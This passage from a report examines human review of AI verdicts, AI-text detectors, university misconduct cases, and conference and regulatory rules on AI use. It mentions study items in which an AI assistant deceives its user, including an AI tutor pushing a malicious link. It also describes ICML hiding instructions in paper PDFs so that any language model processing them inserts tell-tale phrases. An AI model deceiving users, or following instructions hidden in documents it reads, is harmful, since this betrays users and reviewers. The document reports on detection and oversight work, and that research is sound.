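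The paper illustrates the displays with a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. The evidence includes one quotation giving an adult's daily requirement (40 mg) and another giving the amount in 100 g of strawberries (58.8 mg). Someone who sees only the evidence has to compare the two figures themselves, while the full display includes the comparison, the verdict "Accurate" and a confidence of 95%.

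The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the ten groups.

| What people saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

A figure caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people without help, but only 67.3% is consistent with the split between right and wrong verdicts. The 45% is estimated from the other two numbers in its row.

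Quoted evidence was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but led to serious over-reliance when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also made people less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong. People followed wrong verdicts even though the score was low, at 62% or less, on every one of those sentences.

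Search results alone made almost no difference, and the group that saw them scored 68.7%. The debate group scored 64.9%, and the debate had no significant effect. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, so people may have ignored much of it.

The harm from showing reasoning with a verdict is very unlikely to be chance, but the benefit from showing quoted evidence is less certain. The researchers compared each of nine displays against no help. If none had any effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one difference as convincing as the one for quoted evidence. When they repeated part of the test with a bonus for accurate work, people with quoted evidence scored 72.4% and people without help scored 68.9%, a gap that could be chance. The bonus didn't stop people from following wrong verdicts.

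### Practice and the value of help

The second wave collected too few ratings per sentence for reliable majority votes, so Jain and colleagues ran the quoted-evidence display again and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. On the 280 sentences, individuals were now right 75.1% of the time and majority votes of about six people were right 84.5%. Using those majority votes raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

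The 89.3% comes from people without help in the first wave and the 91.3% from a later, more practised group, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of the evidence. Practice could explain most of it. By the third wave, individuals without help judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, up from 67.3% in the second wave and almost level with the 75.1% that people had reached with evidence.

The third wave gives a fairer comparison because the researchers ran all its conditions at the same time, with about 470 people in each. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system when majority votes decided the 280 sentences. The AI alone scored 87.7%.

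| What people saw | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full display reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still helped, but practised raters did just as well without seeing any of the AI's work.

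Collecting about six human ratings for each of 280 sentences would take roughly 120 hours at the pace of the raters who produced the 91.3%. The majority verdicts from those ratings got about 67 more sentences right than the AI did, so each additional correct verdict took nearly two hours of work. That may be worthwhile for medical advice, but probably not for film trivia.

### When confidence picks the wrong cases

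Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found much smaller gains from routing in a May 2026 follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which covered more kinds of task. They used exam questions, logic puzzles, long stories, web-search questions and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the analysis used up to three human answers per question.

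The researchers set their cut-offs on 40% of the items and tested them on the other 952, which avoids the main weakness of the Google DeepMind study. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items, the human majority on 49.9%, and the best routing rule on 69.3%. That rule got only about four more items right than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect routing rule could have raised accuracy to about 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items to route to people. On the deception transcripts, its AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance.

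Xu and colleagues also tested a display on 122 items where the AI was least confident. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right (46 items) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (76 items) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| The AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Difference | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (not significant) |

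When the AI's main answer was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition, because these people were no less accurate than people without help. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain, at about 12 points with a margin of error of 14.

A more practical objection is that people who saw the display mostly copied the AI. Their overall accuracy on these items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. An organisation would have paid for human judgement and got roughly the same accuracy as from the AI alone.

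Another method divided each task into smaller questions and had people answer the ones the AI was unsure about. It failed on every deception transcript in the low-confidence test. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The program produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and deterring cats, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A display that breaks up a case has to keep the question the overseer needs to answer.

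The largest test so far also found little benefit from routing. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, unsafe plans and possible deception. They define two quantities that are useful in any such test:

- opportunity: the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong
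- risk: the share of items that the AI gets right and people get wrong

For Claude Sonnet and majorities of three people without help, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. The AI alone was right on 65.3% of items, so always choosing the right source would give an accuracy of 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. A real routing rule captures only part of the opportunity and takes on some of the risk.

Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human group, routing scored an average of 0.3 points below whichever did better alone, people or the AI. That figure overstates routing's performance, because for each combination the researchers used whichever rule did best on the test items. The models' stated confidence was somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, but not enough to identify the cases where people would do better.

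Cases can also be routed by subject. Xu and colleagues noticed, for example, that people tended to spot social manipulation while the AI spotted technical threats. Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into instructions for a language model that chose who should answer each question. On average, this routing scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference well within chance. The patterns from one set of tasks apparently didn't carry over to the next.

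Shi and colleagues also showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. Of the questions that Sonnet got wrong in a separate test, the majority answered 20.6% correctly with this help and 36.7% without it. Shuffling the answers and hiding the scores therefore doesn't seem to prevent over-reliance. It's unclear from the records whether the researchers assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

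The Google DeepMind result probably depended on an AI rater trained for one task, whose confidence dropped on sentences that people could still judge fairly well. The confidence of general-purpose models working on a mixture of tasks was a less useful signal. People are still valuable as a second source, though. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, taking the right answer whenever either a model or the human majority had it would have given 78% to 79% accuracy. Doing the same with Sonnet and Gemini would have given 75%, because the two models shared more of their mistakes.

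### Human readers and AI-text detectors

The choice of readers matters a great deal when the question is who wrote a text. The experts who judged American student essays for Stowe and colleagues did no better than guessing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who regularly used chatbots in their work as editors, writers or teachers did much better.

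The five read 300 non-fiction articles, half written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, all models from 2024. The researchers paraphrased one batch of AI articles. For another, they told the model to avoid the signs of AI writing that the readers had described.

| Who or what judged | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five readers | 99.3% | 0% |
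| Average of the five individually | 86.9% | 5.6% |
| Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% |
| Four people who didn't use AI for writing (60 articles only) | 56.7% | about 52% |

The panel's majority vote misclassified one of 300 articles. That doesn't prove it was better than Pangram, which wrongly flagged three of the 150 human-written articles. The panel wrongly flagged none of those 150, but its underlying false positive rate could still be as high as 2%.

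A single reader was much less reliable than the panel. One of the five caught only 5 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the 30 disguised ones, apparently because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. These failures didn't show up in the majority vote because the readers relied on different clues.

Frequent chatbot use wasn't enough to make someone a good reader. The researchers recruited ten more people with suitable backgrounds, and only four passed two tests of accuracy. The second test used the same 60 articles as the first batch of results, which biases those results in the panel's favour. But selection can't explain the panel's success on the other 240 articles, where it made its only mistake. An organisation should test prospective readers on texts of known origin from its own field, and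 repeat the test as models change, because some of the clues were specific to their time. For example, 63% of the GPT-4o articles included someone called Emily or Sarah.

A panel is too expensive for routine checking, but it could examine the texts that a detector flags. Each of the five readers earned $2 per article, so a panel costs $10 per article. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, 1% of them machine-written, the detector flagged 189 essays, 99 of them wrongly. Having a panel read the flagged essays would cost $1,890, compared with $100,000 for all 10,000. The panel would probably remove fewer of the 99 false flags if the same human writing misleads both the detector and the readers, which this study didn't measure. The fact-checking experiments suggest hiding the detector's verdict from the panel and mixing in some unflagged essays, so that readers don't start by assuming that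 every text is suspect.

### A procedure for local use

An organisation can test whether routing works on its own material. It should first collect a few hundred recent cases with carefully checked answers and have its usual reviewers judge them without seeing the machine's verdicts. Suppose the health charity does this with 600 sentences from its leaflets and gets the following results, which are invented for illustration.

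| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 400 | 384 | 344 |
| 75% to 89% | 120 | 102 | 100 |
| Below 75% | 80 | 48 | 60 |
| All | 600 | 534 | 504 |

The AI alone gets 534 right. If people decide the 80 sentences scored below 75%, the total rises to 546. If they also decide the middle group, the total falls to 544 and they have 200 sentences to check instead of 80. The charity should therefore set the cut-off at 75%. If people did no better than the AI in any group, the charity should look for another way to choose cases, such as sending people every sentence about drug doses.

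People's 12-sentence advantage below the cut-off is uncertain. If people were right and the AI wrong on 20 of the 80 sentences, and the reverse was true on 8, the margin of error is about ten sentences either way. The charity should test the cut-off on a second set of sentences before relying on it. Confirming a small improvement in overall accuracy takes far more data. Xu and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,500 items for a 90% chance of detecting a gain like the one in the Google DeepMind study.

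Showing reviewers quoted evidence without a verdict is a sensible starting point, especially if they are inexperienced. The charity should randomly assign some reviewers to work with this evidence and others without it, then compare the groups' accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. Each case needs the same number of reviewers in both groups, because larger panels vote more accurately. Shi and colleagues found that one of their datasets had about seven judgements per question without help and only three with help, which had made people without help look better than they were.

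The charity also has to check cases above the cut-off. In the example, the AI makes 34 mistakes there, while people leave 20 among the sentences they decide. The charity should regularly mix an unmarked random sample of confident cases into the reviewers' work. If the sample contains many more errors than expected, or if most of the errors concern one subject, it should send more of those cases to people, however confident the AI is.

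The charity should repeat the measurements when the AI, the material or the reviewers change. It can keep a small, random share of routed cases free of any AI help to maintain a current comparison. If reviewers become as accurate without the evidence as with it, as they did in the Google DeepMind study, the charity can stop showing it. That would also save time, since all the displays in that study slowed people down.

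## Rules for acting on a score

A reviewer who has looked at a flagged case still has to decide what to do about it. How reliable the flag must be depends on the action, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If a flag only prompts a teacher to reread an essay, a mistaken one wastes ten minutes. If an organisation uses flags to estimate how common machine writing is, it can subtract the false ones it expects, and no individual is harmed. If a university fails a student because of a flag, a mistaken one may deprive an innocent person of a degree.

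Let *k* be the harm of acting wrongly divided by the harm of wrongly doing nothing. Acting does less harm on average when the probability that the flag is right exceeds

k ÷ (k + 1)

If missing a cheat is ten times as bad as rereading an essay unnecessarily, *k* is 0.1, and rereading is worthwhile once the probability of cheating passes 9%. If punishing an honest student is 20 times as bad as missing a cheat, punishment is justified only above 95%. In the earlier example, where 1% of essays were machine-written, 48% of flags were right, so a flag justifies rereading the essay but not punishing the student.

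### A university drops its detector

In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) told instructors at Washington State University why the university had just ended its contract for Turnitin's detector. The university had run the detector on 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024. Assuming a false positive rate of 1%, the low end of what Turnitin claims, Davis estimated that the detector had wrongly flagged almost 1,485 of them.

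That calculation applies the rate to every submission, although only human-written work can produce a false positive. If AI had written a fifth of the submissions, a 1% rate would give about 1,188 false positives. The rate is a bigger source of uncertainty, because the vendor supplied it and it wasn't measured on the university's own essays.

The memo's other main figure is from the university's hearing boards, which found students "not responsible" in 33% of AI-use cases from 2023 to 2025 because the accuser had submitted a detector's result with no other evidence. The boards cleared these students for lack of proof, so the figure doesn't show how many were innocent. But instructors kept bringing cases that the university's rules already forbade, and each case put a student through a hearing.

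The WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* sets out faculty members' complaints and a reply. Faculty had received no warning of the mid-semester change. Some had used the detector as a prompt to compare an essay with a student's earlier work, and they pointed out that the memo's criticism was mostly of a use that was already banned. They also asked for the data behind the memo's claim of growing student distress, and asked what would replace the tool in online courses that depend on writing. The reply conceded that faculty should have had more notice and could use more tools, but offered no replacement.

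The faculty defended using a flag as a reason to look more closely, but the university gave up that use to stop people from treating flags as proof. It could have first tried a narrower rule, such as refusing to open a case until the instructor had filed evidence other than the flag.

Without a detector, instructors will still suspect students, and their suspicions can be less accurate than a good detector. In the study by Stowe and colleagues, experts who judged American school essays did no better than guessing. Davis accepts that suspicion isn't enough for a finding either, and asks instructors to redesign assessments so that some parts are secure.

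*Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites research published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and Advance HE. Drawing on the views of 244 staff and 91 students, the two organisations concluded that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard, sometimes in minutes. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism-detection tools, wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work.

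### Newby v. Adelphi University

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted an essay for a course. Newby has autism and had worked on the essay with a tutor from the university's support programme. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%. The professor gave it a zero and reported Newby for using AI. Newby denied this and sent the university's integrity officer results from two other detectors, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The officer recorded a violation, ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop and later rejected an appeal.

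In January 2026, the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the violation and ordered Adelphi to expunge it from Newby's record. New York courts check whether the university had a rational basis for its finding and substantially followed its own rules, rather than deciding again for themselves whether the student cheated. The judge found against Adelphi on both points.

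The main problem with the evidence was an email from the professor to Newby. The professor wrote of having expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and suggested that Newby remind the office that the essay "was not written with AI". The judge held that this email undermined the accusation on which the whole case rested. The officer had also failed to consider the two other detector results.

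Adelphi's student code promised students an adviser of their choice, but Newby didn't get one. The officer who had issued the finding also decided the appeal, which in the judge's view made the right to appeal meaningless.

According to Newsday, Adelphi called Turnitin reliable and said that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and on ten years of grading. The judge didn't rule on whether Turnitin's score was correct or treat the two 0% scores as proof of innocence. Those two scores are weak evidence, because an accused student can try several detectors and submit only the favourable results. But they contradicted Turnitin's score, so at least one tool was badly wrong about this essay, and the officer should have addressed the contradiction.

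Adelphi's code requires a preponderance of the relevant information, meaning that a violation must be more likely than not. This standard corresponds to a *k* of 1 in the formula above, which counts punishing an honest student as no worse than missing a cheat. By that standard, a flag could be enough to convict a student wherever AI use is common. In the earlier example, 91% of the flags were right when 10% of essays were machine-written. But that 91% is the same for every flagged student, including the honest ones, and gives them no specific evidence to rebut.

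There is good reason to require other evidence even when a detector is very accurate. Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* says that no single piece of evidence should stand alone and the board looks for corroboration across several sources.

### Other disputes and defensive writing

A university can also successfully defend an expulsion in court without relying on a detector. Steptoe, an American law firm, describes *Yang v. Neprash*, in which a federal court dismissed a lawsuit by a doctoral student expelled from the University of Minnesota. The professor had noticed that the student's exam answers didn't match earlier writing and contained ideas the class hadn't covered. The court found that the student had received detailed notice of the allegations, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal. Like the Newby ruling, the decision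 concerned the fairness of the process more than the accuracy of the accusation.

Other cases are unresolved or never reach a court. A University of Michigan student is suing over a penalty for AI use, arguing that traits related to her disabilities could make her writing look AI-generated. In July 2026, the court ruled only that she couldn't sue anonymously, according to Reason. Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a University of Houston-Downtown student overturned an F through an internal appeal.

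Fear of an accusation also affects people who are never accused. Jacobs, in *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, describes a student whose essay on a Kurt Vonnegut story scored "18% AI-written". Replacing "devoid" with "without" reduced the score to zero. Another student spent hours rephrasing original sentences that detectors had flagged. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

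One of Davis's complaints was that Turnitin showed its results to instructors and not to students. A student who sees the score early can raise a problem before the instructor does, but can also keep changing words until the score falls. Telling students at the start of a course to keep their drafts would be a better early warning.

### Three conferences, three rules

Peer review raises the same problem, because a reviewer may have a chatbot write the report. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, assembled 788,984 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading AI conferences. People wrote half of the reviews, and five language models from 2024 wrote the rest. The researchers tested 18 open-source detectors at thresholds meant to flag between 0.1% and 1% of human reviews, and most were unreliable at catching AI reviews.

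Their own method did better on reviews by GPT-4o and Claude. It has a language model review the same paper, then measures how similar in meaning the suspect review is to the model's review. The test didn't include commercial detectors such as Pangram, so it is only weak evidence about the tools that conferences later used.

For its 2026 conference, ICLR used detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to examine. It promised to act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence of a violation, such as false claims or invented references. Pangram separately estimated that AI had written about 21% of the conference's 75,800 reviews in full, as Naddaf reported in *Nature*. Even a false positive rate of 1% would change that estimate by less than one percentage point. The estimate can therefore be a good guide to the scale of the problem, but it can't prove that a particular reviewer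 used AI.

ICML, another leading conference, hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper instead of using a general detector, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). The instruction was for any language model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion.

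The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked every case. ICML then rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging at least one of the reviews under that rule at 0.0001.

Finding both phrases in a review is much stronger evidence of chatbot use than a judgement about style, because a human reviewer has no reason to use both. But the method catches only people who carelessly give the PDF to a chatbot and paste in its answer. The penalty also affected any co-authors of the rejected papers, whether or not they knew what the reviewer had done.

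The NeurIPS (2026) position paper track, for papers that argue a viewpoint, went furthest in acting on a detector's score. Its rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor edits. The chairs ran the detector Pangram 3.3.2, which divides a paper into passages and reports the percentage it classifies as AI-generated.

| Score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected, no appeal |
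| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone | 79 | Rejected, no appeal |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected, no appeal |
| 80% to 89% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

The chairs checked their test more than most organisations do. They ran it on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. They also switched from passages of about 300 words to passages of about 100, which cut the share of submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%.

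Their evidence on permitted editing is weaker. They had GPT-5.5 edit ten human passages in several ways, and Pangram flagged none of the edits they considered permissible. For any one kind of edit, ten clean results are compatible with a true flag rate of up to about one in four. An earlier version of Pangram flagged most of the abstracts that Gemini polished for Karr and colleagues, although Karr and colleagues' instructions allowed more rewriting. A paper would reach these thresholds only if most of its passages were flagged, so wrongful rejections were probably rare, but the affected authors had no normal way to contest them.

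The third row is the hardest to defend. If Pangram wrongly scored a paper at 60%, an author who had truthfully declared no AI use would have the paper rejected because of that declaration. For the 123 papers in the last row, authors had to provide a version history showing the paper before and after AI edits. The published AI policy hadn't told them to keep one, and someone who had used no AI would have no such edits to show. NeurIPS said it would consider equivalent evidence.

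### What regulators require

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against Workado, which advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. Independent testing on general content found an accuracy of 53%, according to the National Law Review. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the model to classify only academic writing effectively.

Under the final order, Workado may make claims about a detector's effectiveness only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The company must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years. The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy or restrict what customers do with a score. It binds only Workado, but any buyer can ask a vendor for similar evidence, including what kind of text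 the vendor tested.

The European Union's AI Act covers the person who uses the score. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act generally also forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

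These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the EU postponed them for high-risk uses in education and several other fields from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems may never apply to most AI-text detectors in universities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that monitors students during exams as high-risk. Plagiarism checks on submitted essays fall outside that category because they happen after unsupervised work. Systems that determine final grades are high-risk under a separate heading. The draft's education section doesn't mention AI-text detectors, so it is unclear how the Act would treat a detector whose score automatically lowers a grade.

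Awareness may also be a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, people followed wrong verdicts even when the confidence score was low.

### What a fair record contains

An organisation that acts against someone after a flag should be able to show how it reached the decision. The record needs five things:

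1. **The tool and its version.** It should include the date and the settings, since a change in passage length alone moved many NeurIPS papers below 90%.
2. **The threshold.** The organisation should set it before seeing the case and state what the score measures, such as a share of the text or a probability.
3. **The known error rate.** This should come from human texts of similar length and type, with the number tested. "None of 159" tells a hearing more than "99% accurate". The record should also note any group of writers for whom the rate is higher or unknown.
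4. **Independent evidence.** Examples are an invented reference, a version history, or a clear mismatch with work the student did under supervision. A second detector's score is a poor substitute, because both tools may react to the same style.
5. **The person's reply.** The accused person should see the first four items before answering. The record should include the answer, any evidence that came with it, and the decision-maker's response to each point. Someone else should hear the appeal.

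If the fourth item is missing, the organisation has grounds for a conversation with the writer, but not for a penalty.
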